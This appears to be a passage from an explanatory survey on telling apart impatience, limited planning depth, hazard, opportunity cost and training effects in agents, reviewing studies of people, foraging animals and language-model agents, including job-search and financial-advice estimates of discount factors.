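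The models might have kept more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted because they were short-sighted, since generosity in an early round can pay off later. Abels and colleagues therefore looked at the final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for or discount. The models still kept more than predicted, so limited planning can't be the whole explanation. None of the one-off choices involved a delay, so the comparison concerns what the models value and doesn't test whether their stated patience would match their behaviour. But it suggests that answers to isolated questions are a poor substitute for watching an agent in a longer task.

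Kim and colleagues model planning depth in more detail, but they fix γ at 0.99. Their data come from 52 people who guided a pedestrian across simulated roads and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. The method learns one reward function and four policies, each trained on the sum of that reward over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 and 10 for the crossing task). A separate network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation, so the modelled person can look further ahead on an empty road than in front of a car.

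| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no depth limit | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward or planning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

These figures are for episodes held out from training. Limiting the planning depth improved prediction, and letting the depth vary improved it further. But direct imitation, which learns which action people take in each state, predicted better still. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that people plan in the way the model describes.

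The results also don't show that limited depth explains the behaviour better than discounting does, because Kim and colleagues did not fit a lower γ for comparison. Each of the four policies learns its own estimate of the value beyond its cut-off. If those estimates were perfect, all four would favour the same actions, so the inferred depth partly reflects how good the estimates are. On the highway, the measured change in a driver's depth near another car was only weakly reproducible when Kim and colleagues retrained the model. They call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

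### Poor long-run results without impatience

Researchers often call an agent myopic when it does badly in a task with delayed consequences. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for language-model agents in the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in supply-chain management. Four agents play the roles of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer. Each sees its own stock and incoming orders, and decides how much to order from the next agent up the chain. Goods take several periods to arrive, and each agent pays for unsold stock and unfilled orders. The agents know that customer demand varies randomly between 0 and 8.

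The agents reproduced the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than demand, and increasingly so further up the supply chain. The variance of orders grew by 74% to 82%, depending on the models used. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to myopic decisions. One error they set out to test for is underweighting orders in transit, which is well known from studies of people. An agent with a target of 20 units, 8 in stock and 12 on the way should order nothing. If it ignores the 12 on the way, it orders 12 more and ends up with 32.

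An agent that orders too much because it forgets what is in transit is making an error about the present state of the supply chain. A perfectly patient agent could make this error, and a low discount factor γ would not cause it. An order affects no costs until the goods arrive, and from then on it affects both the cost of unsold stock and the cost of unfilled orders. Discounting shrinks both costs, so it gives an agent little reason to order too much. An agent with γ = 0 wouldn't care how much it ordered, since no order changes its costs in the current period.

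*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests agents on something close to the business example. A language model runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and is scored on its cash at the end. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, and it can query the company's databases. Research takes days or weeks to pay off, and mistakes show up later as lost customers. Only three models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8) finished any run with more cash than they started with. None matched a simple rule-based program, and most of the others went bankrupt.

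These results don't justify inferring a low γ. A company can go bankrupt because it spends too little on its product, which could reflect impatience, or because it spends heavily on growth that never comes, which looks like patience. Chen and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.7 cutting spending early to preserve cash. That resembles the business agent's refusal to invest, but the model may have been unable to tell which spending was working, or averse to the risk of running out of money. The simulation hides how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay, so a patient agent could easily misjudge an investment. Chen and colleagues find that better results are associated with inferring hidden facts from noisy data, forecasting delayed effects and responding to competitors.

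Shortening the task is a useful check in simulations like this one. If an agent does just as badly when all the consequences arrive within a few weeks, it may simply be bad at running a company, and neither steep discounting of distant rewards nor a limited planning depth explains its performance well.

### Tests that separate the explanations

An observer can help the agent plan and see whether its choices change. This help should not change the choices of an agent that understands the offer and cares little about later rewards. Suppose the business agent can pay 10 now to receive 25 in 18 weeks. The table shows what the delayed payment is worth to three agents that all refuse at first. The value for the noisy forecaster is an average.

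| | γ = 0.9, plans perfectly | γ = 1, looks nine steps ahead | γ = 1, noisy forecasts with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer, one step a week | 3.8 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Depth doubled, noise variance halved | 3.8 | 25 | 13.2 |
| Trusted, exact forecast supplied | 3.8 | 25 | 25 |
| One step every three weeks | 3.8 | 25 | 8.9 |

The observer can give the agent more computation, letting it reason for longer or search more possibilities. If the agent then accepts an offer it had refused, the refusal probably came from limited planning. If it still refuses, the result is less informative, because the extra computation may not have let it plan much further ahead. With three options a week, an agent that checks every sequence of actions has about 20,000 to compare over nine weeks and 387 million over 18, so doubling its computation would not add even one week.

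The supply-chain study gives a rough example of this test. Teams of reasoning models had a lower median order variance than teams of simpler models from the same developers (12.3 against 18.7 for DeepSeek's models, and 13.9 against 23.1 for OpenAI's). This difference fits a planning limit better than impatience. But the models in each pair also differ in their training, so a cleaner test would give a single model different amounts of time to think.

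The observer can give the agent a forecast, for example that its cash will be 25 higher in week 18 if it invests. The forecast should include the date but no advice, since an agent might follow advice without weighing the delay. The agent also has to believe the forecast, and it is more likely to do so if the source has already been right about several near-term events.

In the supply chain, Jiang and colleagues gave the agents information about current stock and unfilled orders at the other stages, and the variance of orders fell significantly in all four single-type teams tested. This information could not have made the agents more patient, so some of their erratic ordering must have come from not knowing the state of the other stages.

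The observer keeps the payment 18 weeks away but lets the agent act only every three weeks, so the payment is six steps ahead instead of 18. An agent that discounts by the week values the payment as before, while one that looks nine steps ahead can now include it in its plans. The noisy forecaster is unaffected if its errors grow with time, but its forecasts improve if the errors grow with the number of steps it has to imagine.

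An agent that discounts per step could look like a limited planner here. With γ = 0.9 per step, the payment would be worth 13.3 after the change, and the agent would accept. The observer can tell the two apart by moving the payment one step at a time and looking for the sudden drop that a planning cut-off produces.

All three tests work better if the observer finds the highest price the agent will pay, rather than recording only whether it accepts at 10. For example, the agent with γ = 0.95 and a depth of nine weeks would at first pay nothing for the 25, but would pay up to 9.9 after receiving a forecast. It refuses a price of 10 both times, so an observer who recorded only acceptance would wrongly conclude that limited planning had no effect. The rise from 0 to 9.9 shows that the effect was large, and the 9.9 gives the correct γ of 0.95, provided that the agent is sure of being paid and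 has no better use for the money.

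## Telling impatience from risk, opportunity cost and training

An agent that plans perfectly and doesn't mind waiting can still prefer the sooner of two rewards, because the later one might never arrive or because waiting for it might use up time or money that would earn more elsewhere. Engineers can also train an agent, sometimes unintentionally, to act as though later rewards counted for less.

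### A chance that the reward never arrives

The hazard rate is the chance per period that the agent, the task or the promised reward ends. If this chance is h in every period, a reward k steps away survives with probability (1−h)ᵏ. An agent that also discounts by γ weighs its rewards as

r₀ + γ(1−h)r₁ + γ²(1−h)²r₂ + …

which is the ordinary discounted sum with γ(1−h) in place of γ. Suppose the business agent is perfectly patient (γ = 1) but expects a 10% chance each week that the business will close. The improvement is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which comes to 9, so the agent refuses to pay 10. An observer who assumed that the business would last for ever would put its γ below 0.909.

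More data from the same task would not help an observer tell impatience from risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that every policy has the same value whether the agent discounts by γ or doesn't discount and faces a 1−γ chance of dying at each step. The observer therefore has to change the risk, or what the agent believes about it.

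Suppose the owner gives the agent convincing evidence that the weekly chance of closure is 5%. The patient agent, which had expected 10%, would raise the most it would pay from 9 to 19. An agent with γ = 0.9 that had expected the business to last forever would lower the most it would pay from 9 to 5.9. If the observer knows the weekly chance of closure, h, that the agent believes, it can divide the implied discount factor by 1−h to get γ. The owner could instead guarantee the extra earnings even if the business closes, but this works only if the agent would still care about the money after closure.

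### When the agent does not know the risk

An agent may believe that the hazard is constant without knowing how high it is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that such an agent can look like a hyperbolic discounter. The derivation has three steps:

1. If the hazard rate is λ, the probability that a reward survives until time t is e^(−λt).
2. The agent's belief about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low hazards are more likely than high ones.
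3. The agent averages the survival probability over this belief:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic formula with α = k. The curve flattens because a reward is likely to survive a long delay only if the hazard is low, so low values of λ dominate the average at long delays. With k = 0.1 a week, a reward ten weeks away has a 50% chance of surviving, compared with 37% if the agent knew the hazard was exactly 0.1.

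Different beliefs about the hazard rate produce different discount curves. Fedus and colleagues show that a uniform belief between 0 and k gives (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). A gamma distribution, which includes the exponential as a special case, gives a hyperbola raised to a power, the form Schultheis and colleagues used in their tests.

Uncertainty about the hazard can reverse an agent's decision about whether to buy the improvement. An agent that is sure the weekly hazard is 10% refuses to pay 10. If its beliefs about the hazard instead followed the exponential distribution above, with a mean of 10%, it would pay any price, because the hazard might be so close to zero that the income would last almost forever.

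A single γ can also match an agent's best choice while getting its other preferences wrong. Fedus and colleagues simulated an agent that picks one of several paths, where a path i² steps long ends in a reward of i. Each run has a hidden hazard drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.975 picks the right path but misjudges the paths' values. It would prefer a reward of 1 after one step to a reward of 10 after 100 steps, valuing them at 0.98 and 0.80. Averaging over the possible hazards gives values of 0.95 and 1.67, so the second reward is worth more.

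### Changes of mind that risk can and cannot explain

With k = 0.2 a day, an unknown hazard produces the earlier pair of choices, $100 today over $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. On day 30, the agent still prefers to wait for the $110. After 30 days without a loss, its estimate of the hazard has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.03 a day, so it values the $110 at about $107. A hyperbolic discounter with α = 0.2 would value the $110 at $92 on day 30 and take the $100.

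Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object to Sozou's result as an explanation of everyday changes of mind, such as spending money set aside for Christmas, arguing that an agent learning about the hazard should become more willing to wait as time passes. This is right if the two payments can disappear separately, but if a single event would destroy both, the agent's preference between them stays the same. Either way, an observer can distinguish an unknown hazard from hyperbolic preferences by following one offer over time instead of comparing separate offers.

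Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird choosing between watching a raspberry bush and a blackberry bush, while crows might strip the fruit at any time. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, though either crop might ripen early. As days pass without early ripening, the blackberries lose more of their appeal than the raspberries do, because their likely ripening date is still further away.

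For example, suppose ripe raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen by day 10, while ripe blackberries are worth 11 and should ripen by day 15. Crows arrive at a rate of 5% a day, and each day before the likely date accounts for 5% of the chance of ripening. At the start, waiting for the blackberries is worth slightly more to the bird (7.1 against 7.0). By day five, if neither has ripened, waiting for the raspberries is worth more (8.1 against 8.0), and the bird should switch to them.

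The bird's change of mind looks like hyperbolic discounting, but the bird benefits from it. An observer could distinguish the two by telling an agent the exact arrival dates. This bird would then choose the raspberries from the start, while a hyperbolic discounter would still be prone to reversals.

There is some evidence that people expect hazards to fall. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, asked students how likely an opportunity, such as an open seat in a college course, was to last for a further period. The 42 students they analysed gave average probabilities of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53 for opportunities that had already lasted progressively longer. This fits either an unknown hazard or a falling one, but the effect is small. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa had earlier found that people's estimates of their chance of receiving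 a reward fell hyperbolically with delay. Luhmann and Bixter treat that result cautiously because participants had been told to consider their earlier valuations when judging the chances.

### The cost of waiting when there is other work to do

An agent that repeats a task may care about its reward per minute. Suppose it can get 4 after two minutes or 6 after five, and starts again as soon as it receives either. The smaller reward yields 2 a minute and the larger one 1.2, so a patient agent chooses the smaller. An observer who read this as a single choice would conclude that 4γ² is at least 6γ⁵, so γ is at most 0.874 and the discount rate is at least 14.5% a minute.

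The observer can expose this cause by adding a fixed pause after each reward:

| Pause after each reward | 4 after two minutes | 6 after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 a minute | 1.20 a minute |
| 4 minutes | 0.67 a minute | 0.67 a minute |
| 10 minutes | 0.33 a minute | 0.40 a minute |

A rate maximiser switches to the larger reward once the pause exceeds four minutes, but an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.85 per minute takes the smaller reward however long the pause is, and would do so even if it could choose only once.

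The table also shows how rate maximisation can look like hyperbolic discounting. With a pause of b minutes, a reward r after t minutes gives a rate of r/(b + t) per minute. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014) point out in *Rationalizing Decision-Making* that this rate ranks rewards exactly as the hyperbolic formula does with α = 1/b. Lengthening the pause from four minutes to ten would cut the apparent α from 0.25 to 0.1 without any change in the agent's preferences.

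*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* extends this to an agent that also earns something between rewards. If it spends T minutes on other activities between rewards and earns ρ a minute from them, the apparent weight on a reward of r after t minutes is

(1 − ρt/r) / (1 + t/T)

With T = 10 and ρ = 0.5, a reward of 6 after five minutes gets a weight of 0.39, while a reward of 60 gets 0.64. The agent gives up the same other earnings by waiting in both cases, but they are a smaller share of the larger reward. Experimenters find that people discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, and Dasgupta and Maskin note that a cost of waiting would explain it. To distinguish a rate maximiser from a discounter, an observer can therefore multiply both rewards in a choice by ten and leave the agent's other earnings unchanged. A rate maximiser becomes more willing to wait,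 but a discounter that values money in proportion to its amount makes the same choice.

Money has an opportunity cost too. The improvement returns 10% a week on its price. If the business agent has only 10 to spend and could earn 12% a week by buying more stock, it should refuse the improvement however patient it is. The owner can test whether this explains a refusal by temporarily ruling out extra stock. A patient agent would then buy the improvement, while one with γ = 0.9 would still refuse.

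### Evidence from foraging animals

Animals often seem extremely impatient in laboratory tests that offer a small reward soon or a larger one a few seconds later. But an animal might take the sooner reward to reach the next trial faster. Researchers therefore usually add a buffer, a wait after the reward that makes every trial last equally long, as Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) explain in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*. Choosing the larger reward then always earns more per unit of time.

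This correction works only if the animal takes the buffer into account. Suppose a buffer after the reward makes every trial last six seconds, with one more second before the next trial. An animal can have 100 units of juice after one second or 150 after three. The true rates are about 14 and 21 units a second. An animal that ignored the buffer would compare 100 units in two seconds with 150 in four and choose the smaller reward. According to *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, a rate-maximising model fitted to monkeys' choices implied that the monkeys underestimated the buffer at every length tested.

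In the foraging study that Gabaix and Laibson cite, Blanchard and Hayden's *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task than in a Standard Intertemporal Choice Task* (2015), four monkeys alternated between foraging and the standard test. When foraging, a monkey could stay in a "patch" and receive a steadily shrinking amount of juice each time, or leave and wait 4.8 to 12.8 seconds for a fresh patch. A monkey that discounted steeply would stay too long, because it would give little weight to the juice in the next patch.

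Hyperbolic curves fitted to the monkeys' choices in the standard test implied that a reward lost half its value after a delay of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. All four monkeys left their patches much earlier than these curves predicted. The rule that maximises juice per second described their behaviour far better, with no fitted parameters. A monkey's apparent impatience in one task on a given day also didn't predict its behaviour in the other. Hayden (2016) concludes in his review, *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, that standard tests may greatly overestimate how steeply animals discount.

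Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) ran a series of foraging experiments with rats, designed to separate impatience from other explanations of the animals' behaviour (*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*). In the first, eight rats stayed in a patch for about 3.4 more harvests than the rate-maximising rule prescribed. Impatience could explain this, but so could diminishing returns, a reluctance to leave, or a failure to notice delays after the reward.

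Two further experiments narrowed the possible explanations. Kane and colleagues first doubled both the rewards and the delays, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, but the rats stayed for about two more harvests. Diminishing returns could explain that. The researchers then moved three seconds of waiting from after each reward to before it, keeping the total time constant. This should not affect a rate maximiser or an animal with diminishing returns, but the rats left about 2.3 harvests earlier. The rats were not simply ignoring waits after the reward, because another group did respond when those waits were lengthened.

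A quasi-hyperbolic model that included future rewards fitted the data best overall. For some rats, the curve fitted to their foraging predicted their choices in the standard test as well as a curve fitted to that test. Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to connect the two tasks failed partly because researchers used one-parameter discount functions and counted only rewards from the current trial.

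The standard test clearly exaggerated the monkeys' impatience, but the rats seem to have had a real preference for immediate rewards. The most useful experiment for an observer to copy is the one that varies whether the wait comes before or after the reward. If this changes an agent's choices, the agent must care about something besides reward per minute.

### Firms that require high returns

Many managers say they maximise long-run value but turn down projects that would return more than the firm's cost of capital, the average return that its lenders and shareholders require. In a survey of large American companies published in 1995, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that managers required an average return of 12.2% a year after inflation, well above what shareholders had historically earned. If that figure were the managers' discount rate, their yearly γ would be about 0.89.

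Most explanations economists offer don't involve impatience. A firm may have more good projects than its managers can supervise. If it can run only three, and has three that return 15%, it will reject a fourth that returns 12% even if capital costs 8%. In 2016, Ravi Jagannathan and colleagues found more support for this kind of explanation than for a shortage of money. A firm in this position should accept the fourth project if an outside contractor can run it.

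A firm may also refuse a project because it can decide later with more information. Suppose the business agent discounts at 5% a week, and the improvement will earn either 1.2 or 0.2 a week for ever, with equal probability. Buying now for 10 gives an expected gain of 4. But if the agent will learn the true figure in a week, it can wait and buy only if the figure is 1.2, and waiting is worth 6.7 today. The agent therefore turns down an investment with an expected return of 7% a week. If the owner makes the offer now or never, this agent should accept, while an agent with γ = 0.9 would still refuse.

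Managers may set a high required return because they distrust the forecasts they receive. If projects forecast to return 15% actually return 9% on average, a manager who requires a forecast of 15% is in effect requiring 9%. More accurate forecasts should bring the required return down. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may also neglect next year's. This is real short-sightedness, but it comes from the manager's incentives and should weaken if the bonus depends on results several years later.

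### Deadlines, borrowing limits and diminishing returns

A perfectly patient agent that expects the owner to close the books in nine weeks will count only nine weeks of earnings and refuse the improvement. At first, it behaves like an agent with a fixed planning depth of nine weeks. Four weeks later, the agent with the deadline will pay at most 5 for the improvement, while the agent with the fixed planning depth will still pay up to 9.

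An agent may also turn down the improvement because it is short of cash. If it has 12, owes 8 in wages on Friday and can't borrow, buying the improvement could ruin the business. Offering a loan would be a poor test of this explanation, because even a very impatient agent would accept. If it borrowed the whole price and paid 0.5 a week in interest, it would gain 0.5 every week without giving anything up. The owner should instead increase the agent's cash balance without conditions.

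Diminishing returns make large delayed payments look heavily discounted, as in the earlier example of an agent that valued money at its square root. The observer can remove this effect by offering different chances of winning one fixed prize instead of different amounts of money. A 20% chance is worth twice as much as a 10% chance to any agent that maximises expected reward, however it values money.

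| Possible cause | Change in the task | If this is the cause | If the agent is impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in nine weeks | Extend the deadline to 30 weeks | The most it will pay rises from 9 to 30 | With γ = 0.9, it still pays at most 9 |
| Shortage of cash | Add 50 to its balance | It buys the improvement | With γ = 0.9, it still refuses |
| Diminishing returns (square root, γ = 0.9) | Pay in chances of one prize | The implied γ rises from 0.81 to 0.9 | With γ = 0.81, the implied γ stays at 0.81 |

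### Why engineers train with a lower discount factor

Engineers who want an agent to collect the largest total reward often train it to maximise a discounted sum instead. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, illustrate the reason with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They trained it with values of γ between 0.9 and 1 but always scored it on undiscounted reward. Performance peaked at about 0.99, because lower values made the agent neglect later rewards and higher values made learning unstable. They describe discounting as a filter that reduces noise in learning.

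A low training γ can cause behaviour that the designers did not want. In another of their examples, an agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches a goal, or only 0.5 if it spends the step in a puddle. The best route totals −6.5. With a training γ below about 0.7, the agent prefers to sit in the puddle and ends with −11.

For an agent in the puddle, two steps from the goal, leaving carries a total discounted penalty of 1 + γ, and staying forever carries one of 0.5/(1−γ). The penalty for staying is lower when γ² is less than 0.5, which means γ is below about 0.71.

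However, the γ used in training doesn't determine the γ that an observer would infer. Tessler and Mannor prove that, in tasks of limited length, engineers can replace the rewards so that the best behaviour under a γ below 1 also maximises the undiscounted total of the original rewards. The replacement rewards may have to depend on time, and the method fails at γ = 0. An agent trained this way with γ = 0.9 could act as if perfectly patient about the original rewards.

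### The marks that training leaves

If an agent does carry its training γ into its later behaviour, it will discount by the number of actions rather than by calendar time. At 0.99 per action, its weekly γ would be 0.37 in a week of 100 actions, as calculated earlier, but 0.90 in a week of ten. The observer can therefore test for this by changing the number of actions before a reward while keeping its date fixed. An agent that cares about calendar time should choose as it did before.

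The length of training episodes can also make an agent look impatient. Suppose an agent trains on a business that always shuts after 50 weeks, and it can see how many weeks remain. Even with γ = 1, it will learn to buy the improvement early on and to refuse it when fewer than ten weeks of earnings remain. Tessler and Mannor note that the best policy in such a task can depend on the remaining time, which engineers can include in the state. To test for this, the observer can raise the displayed number of weeks. An agent that learned to use that number will start buying again, while an impatient one will not.

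If training episodes end at random, with a 10% chance each week, the agent can't tell when an episode will end. It learns to value the improvement at 9, as in the hazard example. But this valuation may be a habit rather than a belief about the business, so evidence that the business is safe might not change the agent's choices, and the hazard test would then wrongly suggest impatience. Retraining a copy of the agent with longer episodes is a better test, since the copy should become more willing to invest if episode length was the cause.

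Engineers often add a small penalty for every step an agent takes, so that it finishes quickly. With a penalty of 1 a minute, earning 4 after two minutes is worth 2 and earning 6 after five minutes is worth 1, so a perfectly patient agent takes the smaller reward. Two changes would expose the penalty:

- Multiply both rewards by ten. The options are then worth 38 and 55, and the agent waits for the larger one. A discounter's choice stays the same.
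- Let the agent finish its work at once and receive the reward later. The penalty stops when the work does, so the agent no longer minds the delay. A discounter still does.

### Selection across episodes

Training within short episodes can discourage an investment that selection between agents encourages. Suppose engineers train many copies of the business agent, each running its own business, and treat every week as a separate episode. A copy that buys the improvement loses 10 that week and gains nothing until the next, so the weekly training discourages it from buying.

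Now suppose that every 50 weeks the engineers replace the worst-performing copies with duplicates of the best. A copy that bought the improvement in the first week has paid 10 and earned 49, so it is 39 ahead of an otherwise identical copy that never bought it. This outer round of selection favours investment even though no weekly reward does, but only because the improvement carries over from week to week. If the engineers reset every business at the end of each week, buying the improvement would never pay.

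David Krueger and colleagues tested training schemes with an outer loop of this kind and found that it sometimes produced agents that acted to benefit later episodes. Engineers may create a weaker form of this pressure whenever they try several training settings and keep the agent with the best long-run results. They usually compare few agents, though, so it isn't clear how much this matters in practice.

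Selection of this kind also doesn't prove that the surviving agents care about later rewards. They may just have a habit of buying equipment, which persisted because copies with that habit did well. To test this, the observer can offer them a piece of equipment that never pays for itself and an unfamiliar investment, such as a training course for staff, with the same costs and delayed gains as the equipment they usually buy. An agent that weighs later rewards should buy the course and refuse the equipment, while one with only the habit is likely to do the reverse.

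## Estimates for language-model agents

Several groups have estimated how language models weigh the present against the future, but none ran all the tests described in the last two sections. Their estimates of γ range from about 0.2 per day to above 1 per year. Some come from a rule for acting over many periods or from a lifetime of financial advice, and others from single choices between two sums of money. This section omits the Preference-Behavior Model, CEO-Bench and the supply-chain study, discussed earlier, because none of them reported a value of γ.

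### Searching for a job

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) uses John McCall's 1970 job-search problem. The language model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. If it accepts, it earns that wage every day from then on. If it refuses, it collects the benefit and gets a new offer the next day. The prompt gives the size of the benefit, the mean and standard deviation of the wages on offer, the chance that the worker dies in any period, and an instruction to maximise lifetime income.

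The best strategy is to accept any offer above a cut-off, called the reservation wage. Write w* for the cut-off, b for the benefit and w′ for the next offer. The cut-off satisfies

w* − b = g/(1−g) × E[max(w′ − w*, 0)]

where g is γ multiplied by the chance of surviving each day. This is the business investment again. The left side is what the worker gives up today by refusing an offer of w*, and the right side is the value of a possible wage increase on every later day. Suppose the benefit is 100, offers average 200 with a standard deviation of 50, and there is no risk of death:

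| Lowest wage accepted | Implied γ per day |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.83 |
| 250 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 0.998 |

Cook and colleagues estimated γ in three steps:

1. For a given benefit, wage distribution and risk of death, ask the model whether it would accept each of a range of wages. Each prompt contains one offer, so the model describes what it would do at one moment and never lives through the search.
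2. Look for a cut-off. The researchers kept a set of answers only if a jump in the acceptance rate fitted better than a constant rate, the jump was upwards, and the model made errors less than half the time on each side of it.
3. Solve for the γ that makes this cut-off optimal. Sometimes no γ does, often because the model's cut-off is below the benefit.

The tests used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer and gave essentially no usable estimates. Gemma 3, the largest tested, had a clear cut-off nearly every time. The average γ for each model was generally between 0.2 and 0.8. For nearly all models, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 even when the prompt's wording stayed the same.

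Changing the wording changed the estimates a great deal. Many models recognised McCall's problem, so Cook and colleagues also disguised it as a decision about when to sell a financial asset that pays a regular dividend. The table gives the implied γ for each wording, calculated from their regression coefficients. The values are for average wages, benefits and risks, with the benefit below the average wage.

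| Model | Job search | Selling an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Phi 4 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Cook and colleagues suggest that knowing the textbook problem made most of the models act more patiently, but made OLMo 2 and Phi 4 act less patiently. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

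These numbers are implausible as measures of time preference. At a γ of 0.8 a day, a payment a month away counts about a thousandth as much as one today. The prompt also included an instruction to maximise lifetime income and gave the risk of death separately, so a model that followed the instruction and calculated correctly would have a γ of 1.

A model could produce estimates in this range by following a simple rule of thumb, such as accepting any offer above the average wage and ignoring everything else. In the example above, a model using this rule has an implied γ of 0.83. If the benefit rises from 100 to 180, its implied γ falls to 0.50, though its rule hasn't changed. Real time preference should not depend on the average wage or the benefit. The regression shows signs of such a rule, as the implied γ rose with the average wage in six of seven models and fell as the benefit rose in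 five. Gemma 3 didn't show this pattern, but its implied γ dropped by 0.26 when the benefit was above the average wage.

The stated risk of death also works as a hazard test. In the example, raising the daily risk from 1% to 5% should lower a perfectly patient worker's cut-off from about 271 to 235. For a worker with a γ of 0.5, who gives little weight to later days, the cut-off should fall only from about 152 to 149. Cook and colleagues found no clear effect of the risk on the cut-off in seven of eight models, and in the eighth, OLMo 2, the cut-off rose with the risk. So most of the models either discount extremely steeply or ignored the risk. The second explanation seems more likely, because their implied γ also varied with the wages and benefits.

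Cook and colleagues stated the risk and the distribution of offers, which removed some of the uncertainty about what the models believed. They assumed that the models valued income in proportion to its amount. They did not rule out risk aversion, which would also make a worker accept an early offer, or a failure to work out the value of waiting. Comparing Phi 4 with its two reasoning versions doesn't settle whether planning was the problem, because reasoning was associated with a higher γ in the job-search wording and a lower one in the asset wording, and the reasoning versions made more errors around their cut-offs.

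Cook and colleagues also tried to change the models' patience. Giving a model a persona, such as a secretary from Georgia, had almost no effect on its answers. Control vectors worked better on some models. To make one, researchers run a model on pairs of prompts that differ in only a few words and record the difference in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model answers other prompts.

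A control vector for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's implied γ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3's. Cook and colleagues also made a vector for patience and found that the two worked about equally well. If a vector for risk tolerance can change the estimate as easily as one for patience, the estimate probably doesn't measure patience alone.

### Financial advice for a whole life

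Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found the opposite of impatience. They asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing, and kept the answers of 952. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Each year the simulation went through the following steps:

1. Draw a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replace the figures in it with those of the simulated person.
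2. Send the prompt to GPT-5.2, which has no memory of earlier years.
3. Use a second language model to turn the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. Draw random changes in income, employment and investment returns, and move on to the next year.

To estimate γ, they used a standard economic model of saving over a lifetime, which includes taxes, unemployment, retirement benefits and the chance of dying at each age. The reward depends on each year's consumption, with each extra dollar worth less than the last. They looked for the γ and the degree of risk aversion that would make the model's best plan match two features of the advice: savings relative to income during working life, and the share of savings in stocks at every age.

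The best fit for GPT-5.2 was a γ of 1.034 a year, which is outside the usual range of 0 to 1 and corresponds to a discount rate of −3.3% a year. If this estimate is taken literally, GPT-5.2 would give consumption at 65 almost four times the weight of consumption at 25, before allowing for the chance of dying in between. The sum of rewards is still finite because nobody in the model lives past 90. The estimates were similar for Gemini 3 Flash (1.054) and GPT-5.6 Terra (1.032).

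A γ above 1 is a sign that the economic model omits a reason for the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may allow for money people want to leave to their heirs, though the prompts rarely mentioned this. They also suggest that it may recommend more saving than it estimates people need, because people often fall short of their targets.

The assumed reward could also have raised the estimate. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth c^(−ρ) to someone who consumes c, where ρ is their risk aversion. If nothing is uncertain and savings earn interest at a rate r, the best plan makes consumption grow at a rate g that satisfies

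γ = (1+g)^ρ / (1+r)

Suppose the interest rate is 2% and the advice makes consumption grow by 1% a year. The implied γ is 0.990 if ρ = 1, but 1.033 if ρ = 5.3, the value that Choukhmane and colleagues estimated. A high ρ means that people strongly dislike uneven consumption, so they would accept less now and more later only if γ were very high. This kind of model uses one parameter for both the dislike of risk and the dislike of uneven consumption, so cautious advice about stocks can raise the estimate of patience. The full model also includes uncertainty, which gives people another reason to save, so the formula shows only the direction of the effect.

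Much of the advice also seems to follow rules of thumb. About 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of recommended retirement withdrawals were no more than 4% of savings, in line with a popular rule for retirees. When a simulated person lost their job, income fell by about half and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting consumption by a similar percentage, even when the person had plenty of savings. A patient planner would have used some of those savings to keep consumption steady. The estimated γ therefore describes the savings that result from the advice, but not how GPT-5.2 arrived at it.

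A more detailed prompt changed the estimate. It supplied all the relevant facts about the person and the economy, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. The implied γ fell to 0.990, which corresponds to a rise in the discount rate from −3.3% to 1% a year. The advice also relied less on round numbers.

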